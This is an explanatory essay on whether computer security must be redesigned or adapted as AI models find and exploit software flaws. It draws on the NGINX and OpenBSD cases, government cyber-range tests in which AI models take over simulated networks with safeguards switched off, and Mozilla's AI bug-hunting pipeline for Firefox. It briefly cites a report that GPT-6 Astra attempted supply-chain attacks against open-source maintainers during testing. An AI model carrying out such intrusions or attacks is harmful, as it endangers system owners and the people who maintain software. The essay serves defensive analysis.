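# Must computer security be redesigned to withstand AI-enabled attacks, or can existing defences be adapted?

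## How computer security works today, and what redesign would mean

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data against people who want to read, change or disable them without permission. Much of it is a cycle of repair in which somebody finds a flaw in a program, the maker publishes a fix and users install it. Other protections limit the damage in the meantime. AI systems can now find such flaws in hours, including some that experts overlooked for decades, and can turn many of them into working attacks. Some security engineers think the cycle still works if organisations run it faster and with AI's help. Others think it cannot keep up, and that software and networks need to be redesigned so that whole kinds of attack fail.

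### The life of a flaw

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to make a system do what it should not. An *exploit* is a working method, usually code, for using a vulnerability to attack a system. Most vulnerabilities discovered each year are variants of known patterns, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

One flaw that came to light in 2026 was in NGINX, a web server program that receives requests from visitors' browsers and decides where to send them. NGINX runs in front of about a third of all websites. In SC Media's *Critical bug in F5 NGINX actively exploited*, Sam Decker, a threat analyst at Blackpoint Cyber, likened NGINX to the front door of nearly every modern web application.

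NGINX is written in C, which leaves memory management to the programmer and doesn't check that data fits in the space reserved for it. In 2008 developers introduced a bug into the part of NGINX that rewrites web addresses. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting critical NGINX vulnerability (CVE-2026-42945)* explains that the server calculated the space for a rewritten address under one set of rules and filled it under another. A crafted request could therefore run past the end of the reserved space and overwrite the memory next to it. Languages such as Rust and Go offer *memory safety*, which stops programs from reading or writing memory they should not, so the same mistake in those languages would ordinarily have caused an error instead.

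On 18 April 2026 the security company depthfirst ran its AI system over the NGINX source code. In six hours the system identified five suspected flaws, including one that nobody had reported for eighteen years. According to depthfirst's *NGINX Rift*, the company reported its findings privately on 21 April, and NGINX's developers confirmed four of the five on 24 April. F5, the company that oversees NGINX, released a fix and a public advisory on 13 May.

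Software makers need these weeks of secrecy because a good fix has to close every path to the flaw without slowing or breaking the rest of the program. CSET warns against "patching the exploit", which means blocking one method of attack without fixing the underlying flaw, so a slightly different attack still works.

Once a fix is published, attackers can try to exploit the flaw before defenders install it. F5's advisory identified the fix for defenders, but anyone else could use it to work out where the flaw was, and depthfirst published a demonstration exploit once the fix was out. The makers of Linux systems such as AlmaLinux, Ubuntu and Debian had to prepare their own packages, which each administrator then had to install. The time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system is the *patch gap*. On 16 May, three days after the advisory, the security firm VulnCheck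 recorded attack attempts on its decoy servers. It counted roughly 5.7 million servers on the open internet with a potentially vulnerable version, though it thought that far fewer had the configuration the attack requires.

Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). That median includes flaws that no one attacks within days, so it does not describe the NGINX race in particular, but it indicates roughly how far ordinary practice is from three days.

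Attackers can also learn of a vulnerability before a fix exists, in which case it is called a *zero-day*. If criminals had run a similar six-hour scan in early April and kept it secret, NGINX's users would have had no fix to install.

In *The day after the zero-days*, Niels Provos (2026) describes adding networking code in November 1998 to OpenBSD, an operating system known for strict code review. He reviewed the code, but for twenty-seven years it contained an error that could crash the system. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the error, and OpenBSD's developers fixed it with three lines of code on 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced the discovery. heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* notes that anyone who installed patches automatically was safe by the time of the announcement.

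### The layers behind the fix

Because fixes sometimes come late, organisations rely on *defence in depth*, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not give an attacker everything. In one such layer, modern operating systems shuffle where a program's parts sit in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know where to aim. The Hacker News (2026) reports that with this shuffling switched on, as it is by default on AlmaLinux, the NGINX flaw normally lets an attacker crash the server but not run commands on it. AlmaLinux's maintainers still told users to treat the update as urgent because, they said, running commands would be difficult but not impossible.

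If the attacker does take over the web server, access control limits what they can do with it. Under the principle of least privilege, each program and each employee has only the access that the job requires, so a server that displays product pages has no permission to read the payroll. Separation limits what the attacker can reach from there. Firewalls divide a network into parts, and a sandbox confines a program to a small part of its machine. Provos gives the example of blocking outbound traffic. In December 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. The serious attacks depended on the captured machine fetching more malicious code from the internet, so they would have achieved much less on a network that blocked such outgoing connections.

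Monitoring comes next. Software and staff search each machine's activity records for signs of an intruder and cut off whatever looks compromised. If all of this fails, recovery depends on backups that the intruder cannot alter and on people who have practised restoring them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends placing boundaries in series, so that an attacker has to cross one after another, because they give defenders time to update. How much time depends on the kind of boundary. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) distinguishes *friction*, which makes an attack slow or tedious but not impossible, from a *hard barrier*, which an attacker cannot overcome through patience and repeated attempts. Login codes sent by text message are an example of friction, while the absence of a network path is a hard barrier. *Zero trust* applies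 the idea of hard barriers to a whole network by requiring the receiving system to authenticate and authorise every request, wherever it comes from.

Many organisations keep track of all this with the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The current version, from NIST (2024), sorts the results that an organisation should aim for under six functions:

- Govern: management sets the strategy, the rules and who is responsible.
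- Identify: the organisation knows its systems, its suppliers and the risks to them.
- Protect: safeguards such as access control and secure configuration are in use.
- Detect: staff find and analyse possible attacks in good time.
- Respond: they contain an incident and report it.
- Recover: they restore what the incident damaged.

An organisation writes down which of these results it achieves today (its current profile) and which it wants to achieve (its target profile), then works to close the gap. In the NGINX case, that would have meant knowing in advance which machines run NGINX, who updates them, and who may take a website offline on a Saturday. NIST deliberately does not prescribe methods, so a company may protect its web server either by patching it within a day or by replacing it with one that lacks the weakness.

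### Adaptation, redesign and staged replacement

*Adaptation* means keeping the present design of software and networks while making existing defences faster, wider or better prioritised. *Redesign* means changing how software, networks or cryptography are built so that a kind of attack is no longer possible. *Staged replacement* carries out a redesign one component at a time while the old system keeps running.

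Take a company whose web server is a C program with a customer database behind it. The table shows what each course would change.

| | Adaptation | Redesign | Staged replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Scan the C code with AI, fix what turns up, install updates within a day | Rewrite the server in a memory-safe language and prove its most critical parts correct | Rewrite the part that reads strangers' requests first and leave the rest in C for now |
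| Network | Tighten firewall rules, filter known attack patterns, watch the traffic | Remove every path the server does not need and check identity on each request | Put an identity-checking gateway in front of the old server, then close paths one by one |
| Cryptography | Change keys more often and switch off obsolete settings | Move to post-quantum methods throughout | Run old and new methods side by side until all visitors' browsers support the new |
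| Procedures | Approve emergency patches in advance and let AI sort the alarms | Open a customer's record only to staff with a current support ticket for that customer | Apply the new rule to outside contractors first, then to everyone |

Several of these entries follow Anthropic's advice, which includes patching internet-facing programs within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Provos recommends the ticket rule, in which a separate system checks that the ticket is real, so a hijacked support account exposes one customer's record instead of the whole database. *Post-quantum cryptography* means newer encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. *Formal verification*, the proof in the first row, is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property.

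A redesign in one row does not make up for a weakness in another. Writing the server in Rust would have prevented the NGINX overflow, but it would not stop a thief who has the administrator's password. Better cryptography would not help with either problem. The columns also overlap. For example, blocking outgoing connections may need only a firewall that the company already owns, but it makes one kind of attack impossible, so it is a small redesign of the network by the definition above.

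### What the two sides ask for

In *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, the security columnist Goldfarb (2026) argues that existing defences can be adapted. The article discusses virtual patching, which blocks attacks before they reach a program whose flaw has not been fixed. Goldfarb holds that even with AI speeding up the discovery and use of flaws, virtual patching comes down to defence in depth and sound application security.

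Some evidence suggests that AI has not changed the basic ways attackers get in. Research from the August 2026 Black Hat security conference found identity or privilege involved in 75% of completed investigations, and Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) concludes that AI is accelerating both attack and defence without replacing the attack paths that defenders know. If most intruders use somebody else's credentials or misuse excessive rights, rewriting the world's C code would be expensive and would address only a minority of break-ins. However, the 75% figure covers past intrusions, and the mix may shift as exploits get cheaper.

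This side mostly asks for familiar measures. Rich Baich, the security chief of AT&T, and Hugh Thompson, who chairs the RSAC conference, told organisations in July to concentrate on prevention and identity security, Axios reports. Dick O'Brien of Symantec wants organisations to go beyond patching and assume that attackers will exploit their software, according to Coker (2026) in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. In *The Clock Has Run Out on Traditional Cybersecurity*, Talbot-Hubbard (2026) argues that quarterly scans and manual handovers are obsolete and that continuous checks, automated investigation and rehearsed recovery should replace them, but that ripping out existing technology and starting over is "rarely the answer".

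In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, makes the opposing argument that defenders have to find every flaw while an attacker needs only one. It cites Mozilla, which used AI to find and fix 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous fifteen months together. Galois finds this terrifying because attackers can run the same search on programs whose makers are less diligent. Mozilla is more hopeful because it considers defects finite. Changing how software is built can remove a whole kind of flaw, including instances nobody has found, whereas a patch removes only one flaw. Flaws in NGINX and OpenBSD survived for eighteen and twenty-seven years, even though both were known for careful code.

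Galois therefore asks for proofs that the most critical components behave as intended. These components keep programs out of each other's memory, control access and handle cryptography. Galois expects AI to do much of the proving, which used to take too much expert labour. Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson of New York University ask for memory-safe languages, sandboxing and formal verification from the start because, according to NYU Tandon's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, attacks now cost under a dollar and automated patching alone cannot counter them. David Weston of Microsoft makes similar requests in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026). He thinks that older defences relied on serious flaws being scarce and that AI has ended that scarcity. He would use the productivity that engineers gain from AI to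 build safer software.

Many people belong to neither camp. Provos sounds like Galois in writing that "there is no winning this race on patch cadence", but proposes leaving most code as it is and changing the infrastructure around it, with hardware login keys, blocked outgoing traffic and lists of permitted programs. Provos says that none of these controls is new. Anthropic tells organisations to patch faster and to design for a break-in. It would require a justification for any new C code but sees no need to rewrite existing C code.

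Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the system. Phones, browsers and large internet services are easy to test and update, so continuous patching should eventually favour the defence, perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. The essay is less optimistic about *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power grids, and about *legacy systems*, old systems still in use that are hard to update, often because the maker no longer supports them. It recommends wrapping systems that can't be patched in tightly controlled layers and restricting their internet access. A company that followed this advice might update its web server every day but leave the software in its twenty-year-old warehouse controller unchanged and secure the network around it instead.

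## What AI changes for attackers, and which defences depended on the old conditions

Putting tightly controlled layers around an old warehouse controller helps only if the layers are hard to break. Firewalls, login systems and sandboxes are programs and have flaws too. Defenders have trusted them because those flaws were rare and took a lot of skilled work to find. David Weston of Microsoft argued in a keynote at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026 that AI is ending these conditions. Microsoft (2026) announced the talk as *The End of Rare: Defending When Offense Is Cheap*.

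### Weston's scarcity argument

The argument is about security boundaries, the points where a system separates things that should not reach each other. Weston's examples in IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026) include network divisions, authentication, encryption and hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual computers apart on one physical machine. Every rule a company sets depends on boundaries like these. A rule that only the finance team may open the payroll file gives little protection if any program on the machine can break out of its sandbox and read the disk.

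Flaws in the boundaries were scarce, so most attackers bypassed the boundaries. Researchers document tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, but Weston counted only 90 exploits a year in real attacks, CIO Dive reports. Most attacks began with stolen credentials, phishing or some other way of tricking someone.

This would explain why 75% of the investigations reported at Black Hat involved identity or privilege: attackers stole passwords because exploits were expensive. If this is right, the share of break-ins that start with a flaw should rise over the next year or two. It may not rise if stolen passwords remain cheaper even as exploits fall in price, and there is some evidence for that. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems. In most of these cases, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than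 defenders* (Martin, 2026), they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

Weston's main evidence that flaws are no longer scarce is Microsoft's own workload. By the time of his keynote, the company's Security Response Center was processing about nine times as many vulnerabilities a month as in March, and the number was doubling every six weeks. These figures are consistent, since the roughly twenty weeks in between allow a little over three doublings. The ninefold rise counts flaws that one company is processing and patching, so it measures discovery, not attacks. Weston said nobody knows whether the curve will hold. If it held for a full year, the monthly number would grow about 400-fold, so it will presumably flatten well before then.

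An attacker needs a way to exploit a flaw after finding it, so Weston also looked at how many flaws AI can turn into exploits. Microsoft's internal scanning system, MDASH, found more than 200 vulnerabilities in the company's version of Linux. An added module automatically produced proofs of concept, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw is real, for 182 of them. Some only cause a crash, but Weston said many of the 182 were fully working exploits. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, AI produced only about 157 working exploits.

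The two success rates, roughly 90% and 17%, differ partly because ExploitGym is stricter, counting a success only if the model runs its own commands on the target. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. On that estimate, the model would have succeeded on about a quarter of the flaws that do. ExploitGym also switches off standard protections, so some of the successful attacks would fail on a well-configured machine.

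Weston therefore concludes that defenders should make software safer instead of trying to answer each exploit with a faster patch. Attackers have no auditors, compliance rules or release procedures to slow them down, so defenders would lose what he calls "hand-to-hand combat". But the abundance of flaws is not quite enough to show that redesign is necessary, because defenders can run the same searches as attackers. If they clear a program of flaws first, flaws in it become rare again without a redesign.

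### What the models did in tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic restricted access to a small group of technology companies through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before attackers had similar tools.

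The most informative outside tests come from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to take over from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company and requires 32 steps from an intruder who already has some access to the network. In the first test, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute's caveats. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

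It then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for the models to find, and it followed many of the recommended practices for defending a company network. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, which the table shows alongside the earlier results. The 6-in-10 figure and the GPT-5.5 result come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

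| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company, no planted weakness) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
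| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin reports that both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

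As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

The result was obtained without the public version's safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have repeated it with that version. Safeguards offer less protection against people who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November 2026, open models would match it between March and June 2027. That is a rough extrapolation, and the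 institute cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

The absence of defenders seems to me the most important of these conditions. Fifteen hours is long enough for an alert security team to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. That is less reassuring for a company whose staff go home at six, because the fastest run, if started at seven in the evening, would have finished shortly after midnight. The published success rates do not separate the effect of the setup error from the models' skill, so the institute would have to repeat the test on a corrected network to measure that effect.

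The technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network whose design had passed a security review, so it had much of what supporters of adaptation recommend for keeping intruders out. These defences stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two Astra models took over the network in every run they completed. The result counts against relying on careful configuration alone. It does not show how well the same network would have done with monitoring, which supporters of adaptation also recommend.

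Tests on individual programs show a similar rise but also a limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. So exploitable flaws in some targets remain hard to find, even for a model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify for that rating by developing working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention.

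Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model descriptions of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and leaves the standard protections switched on. The perfect score suggests that these protections no longer delay attackers much once a flaw is known. However, the benchmark stops when the model can run its own code inside the browser's sandbox. An attacker would still have to break out of the sandbox to take over the computer.

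### Whether Mythos was really a jump

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, partly because GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about Anthropic's claims on finding flaws and on exploiting them.

Epoch combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into one index and plotted the models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The critics had often compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which did perform similarly, or used benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

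Disclosures of severe vulnerabilities by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may reflect more searching rather than a model that is better at finding flaws, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the new model. The company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. I think this is weaker evidence about discovery than it sounds, because recognising a flaw in a selected passage of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

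Epoch's better example is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its developers had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding issues than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, and that the new model's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* likewise dates a notable jump to Opus 4.6, two months earlier.

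This corrects the usual story about April 2026 but does little to weaken Weston's argument. If older and cheaper models could already find many flaws, the scarcity had started to end before anyone announced it. False alarms also matter, because checking them used to take up attackers' time as well as defenders'.

Progress has continued since Epoch's review. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested whether generally available models could find a critical V8 flaw that was not in their training data. No model could find it in May. In July one found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for about $4. Xint sells this kind of search and tested only one flaw, so these prices may not be typical. The AI Security Institute's broader measure also shows improvement. It tracks how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need.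 In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### A constant share of a growing total

Attackers are exploiting more vulnerabilities, but about the same share of those known, though one would expect that share to rise if exploits have become so much easier to produce. Researchers had recorded over 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's November article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

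In absolute terms, 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 exploited flaws. The 2025 total was below 50,000, so the same share gives fewer than 700. (Weston's figure of 90 a year is far lower than either, so it presumably rests on a narrower definition.)

The constant share is reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that the price of writing an exploit was not the main thing protecting the other 98.6%. If it had been, the share should have risen as the price fell. Some flaws are in software that few people use, some are out of an outsider's reach, and attackers who already have one good way in do not need another. Much of the growth comes from software makers searching their own code, as Mozilla did with Firefox, and many of those flaws are fixed before any attacker learns of them.

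But a defender's workload depends on the number of flaws, not the share that attackers exploit. Suppose the products a company uses account for one in a hundred of all recorded flaws. In 2025 it had fewer than 500 fixes to install, of which at most seven closed flaws that attackers were using. In 2026 it has 1,000, of which fourteen do. It must install twice as many fixes or get better at guessing which fourteen matter. The stable share also means that exploitation has kept pace with discovery. If attackers had lacked the people to exploit the extra flaws, the share would have halved. The share may still rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws that became public in the autumn.

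Neither number measures break-ins, because each flaw counts once whether attackers use it against a single ministry or ten thousand shops. The best running account of attacks comes from the NCSC, and it changed during the autumn. In late September there had been no rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. On 3 November officials still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation, although the agency's chief, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

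Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers are carrying out intrusions with AI agents, using software originally made for testers whom companies hire to probe their defences. The software runs on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to better ones. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts. None of the weaknesses they used was new, and the NCSC thinks that established good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents' activity is also easy to detect, though the agency warns that future versions may be stealthier.

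This is good evidence that existing defences can be adapted to the attackers of autumn 2026, but weaker evidence about 2027, because these tools mostly run on models well behind the ones that solved Zero Energy. The NCSC seems to recognise the difference, as it titled its reaction to the Zero Energy result *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Flaws and deception

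Attackers have switched between exploiting flaws and using deception before. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) divides the history of attacks by whether they depended mainly on vulnerability or deception. In attacks through vulnerability, the intruder exploits a flaw that many machines share and does not much care whose machines they are. In attacks through deception, the intruder picks a target, poses as someone who belongs there and may stay hidden for months.

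Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, was on the security team of an investment bank in January 2003 when SQL Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), spread across the internet. It reached essentially every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. The bank had a competent security team and a programme for managing vulnerabilities, but neither helped much, and the bank cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched. Worms like Slammer did not have to deceive anybody, because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Healey uses an estimate that these worms caused over $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars.

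Deception became more important afterwards for several reasons. Microsoft, whose insecure software the worms had used, stopped work on new Windows features for two months and retrained 8,500 employees in secure design. A security industry emerged, selling layered defences. Professional criminals and intelligence agencies, which had reasons to stay hidden, also became more active. Software flaws remained important in large-scale attacks such as ransomware, where criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment.

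Healey expects flaws to dominate again in the near term, because AI is uncovering tens of thousands of them and defenders will struggle to patch them all. He says that the time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first confirmed use in an attack has shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years. Not every flaw is exploited that quickly, since attacks on the NGINX flaw took three days to appear, but that is still far less than ten months. He also cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned known flaws into eight distinct exploits within a few hours for well under $20,000. He thinks defenders may eventually have found and fixed the old flaws, and deception may then regain its importance. Until then, AI-driven defence would mainly protect organisations with large security budgets and the customers of big AI companies and platforms.

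The evidence that attackers are returning to software flaws is mixed so far. Black Kite's *Working Exploits Now Cost $3.61. Reactive Defense Can't Survive That* (2026) reports from Black Hat that in several groups of intrusions phishing was losing ground to direct attacks on internet-facing equipment, which most organisations patch last. But Black Kite sells risk assessments, and the 75% figure from the same conference points the other way. AI also helps attackers deceive people, and Healey cites a report that AI-written phishing now outperforms human testers. Flaws could therefore cause many more break-ins than they do today without causing more than deception does. Healey expects long espionage operations against determined defenders to remain difficult even with AI.

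Both sides of the redesign debate can use his history. Layered defences and patching helped end the age of worms, which supports adapting existing defences. But Microsoft's change in how it built software also helped, and that is closer to what Weston wants today. Such a change was probably easier then, because one company's products were behind the worst outbreaks. AI now finds flaws in programs from thousands of makers, including many with fewer employees than the 8,500 Microsoft retrained.

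### Which assumptions are failing

The older defences relied on four assumptions about attackers, and AI has weakened some more than others. The one organisations are least likely to have written down is that attackers would avoid tedious work. A forgotten key on an obscure server could go unnoticed for years because nobody had the patience to look for it. The NCSC now expects an AI agent to find such a key in minutes. Defences that only make attacks tedious therefore lose much of their value, while those that block attacks outright keep theirs.

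| Assumption | Defence that relied on it | How far it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws are rare | Trust in firewalls, sandboxes, hypervisors and login systems as boundaries that hold | **Failing for most software.** Microsoft's monthly caseload rose ninefold from March to August, and recorded flaws more than doubled in a year. The hardest targets are holding: GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. |
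| Exploits take time | Installing fixes over weeks, and postponing flaws that look hard to exploit | **Failing in capability, less so in use.** Microsoft's system produced proofs of concept for 182 of about 200 Linux flaws, but attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. |
| Skilled attackers are few | The hope of small organisations that no expert will bother with them | **Starting to fail.** A median takeover of Zero Energy cost $168, but with safeguards off and nobody defending. Open models trail by roughly four to seven months, and the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. |
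| Tedium deters | Obscure servers, long chains of small obstacles and other kinds of friction | **Largely failed where nobody is watching.** AI agents search exhaustively and do not tire. They are still noisy, so monitoring can catch them. |

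## Finding and fixing the flaws in existing code

The strongest argument for adapting existing defences is that software makers can use the same models as attackers to find flaws in their own code and fix them first. Mozilla has published a detailed account of trying this with Firefox.

### How Mozilla searches Firefox

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes Mozilla's early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, in which the models read risky code and reported what looked wrong. The models raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. A model can produce a plausible but mistaken report in seconds, and an engineer needs much longer to show that it is mistaken.

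Newer models can test their own suspicions. Mozilla built a *harness*, software that lets a model run programs and see what happens, on top of the machines it already used for *fuzzing*. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs in the hope that one makes it misbehave. The search now goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers and automated signals pick a file or function that seems worth searching. The harness starts a temporary virtual machine, tells the model that this code contains a bug and asks for a test that triggers it.
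2. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis about how it could fail.
3. It writes a test case, often a small web page, and runs it. If the model can't reproduce the failure, it drops the idea.
4. The pipeline compares each confirmed finding with the bugs Mozilla already knows about and removes duplicates.
5. Engineers rate what remains. A flaw is "high" if ordinary browsing can trigger it, "moderate" if the victim would have to do something unusual, and "low" if it does little harm.
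6. Engineers write a fix, and others review and test it.
7. The fix goes out in the next suitable release.

One of the flaws was in how Firefox handled tables. A web page can make a table cell span several rows, and Firefox capped the number of rows because it stored that number in 16 bits, which can hold values only up to 65,535. A value of zero, which makes the cell span all the remaining rows, bypassed the cap. The model wrote a very short page that combined a zero with more than 65,535 rows, so the number no longer fitted in 16 bits. Fuzzers had missed this for years, probably because random inputs seldom combine a zero with that many rows.

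Mozilla doesn't build exploits for the flaws it finds. It assumes that an attacker could exploit any serious memory error with enough effort, and uses the time saved to find more flaws. A high severity rating therefore doesn't mean that the flaw alone would let an attacker take over a computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out.

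Anthropic sent Mozilla the first large batch of reports, 112 in two weeks, after searching Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, including 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla then ran its own pipeline with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found 271 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 150 in April. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

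These 271 flaws were among the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in April. It fixed between 17 and 31 a month during 2025, then 61 in February 2026 and 76 in March, according to figures reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Of the other April flaws, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself. It found about a third of those 111 with Mythos Preview but fixed them in other releases, a third with other models, and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. The AI pipeline therefore found roughly 345 of the 423, or four in five.

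The increase from 22 to 271 reflects how the search was run as well as which model was used. The 22 came from a two-week exercise by another company, while the 271 came from a pipeline that Mozilla's engineers had spent weeks adjusting to Firefox. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better harness. The effort also needed many people, with more than 100 contributing code.

### Whether Firefox's flaws are running out

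Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes optimistically from this work that "the defects are finite" and that the tools are becoming good enough to find them all. Until now, it argues, browser makers could only hope to make exploits expensive. Automated tools missed many flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code, so an attacker could pay experts for months to find one, while the defender could not afford to search all the code that thoroughly. If machines can find whatever the best people can, the attacker's advantage shrinks. Mozilla also reports that the AI has found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that the code does not also contain stranger flaws beyond the reach of human researchers.

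Any program that stays the same has a finite number of flaws, so the claim is only useful if the number left falls quickly. The monthly counts since April could test this, but Mozilla has changed how it counts. It used to bundle flaws found by its own staff, and the three bundles in Firefox 150 contained 154, 55 and 107 flaws. For its July release, Mozilla (2026) listed 60 flaws individually, plus three bundles. For the August release, Mozilla (2026) listed 54 individually, plus four bundles. The total for each of those months could therefore be anywhere from about 60 to several hundred.

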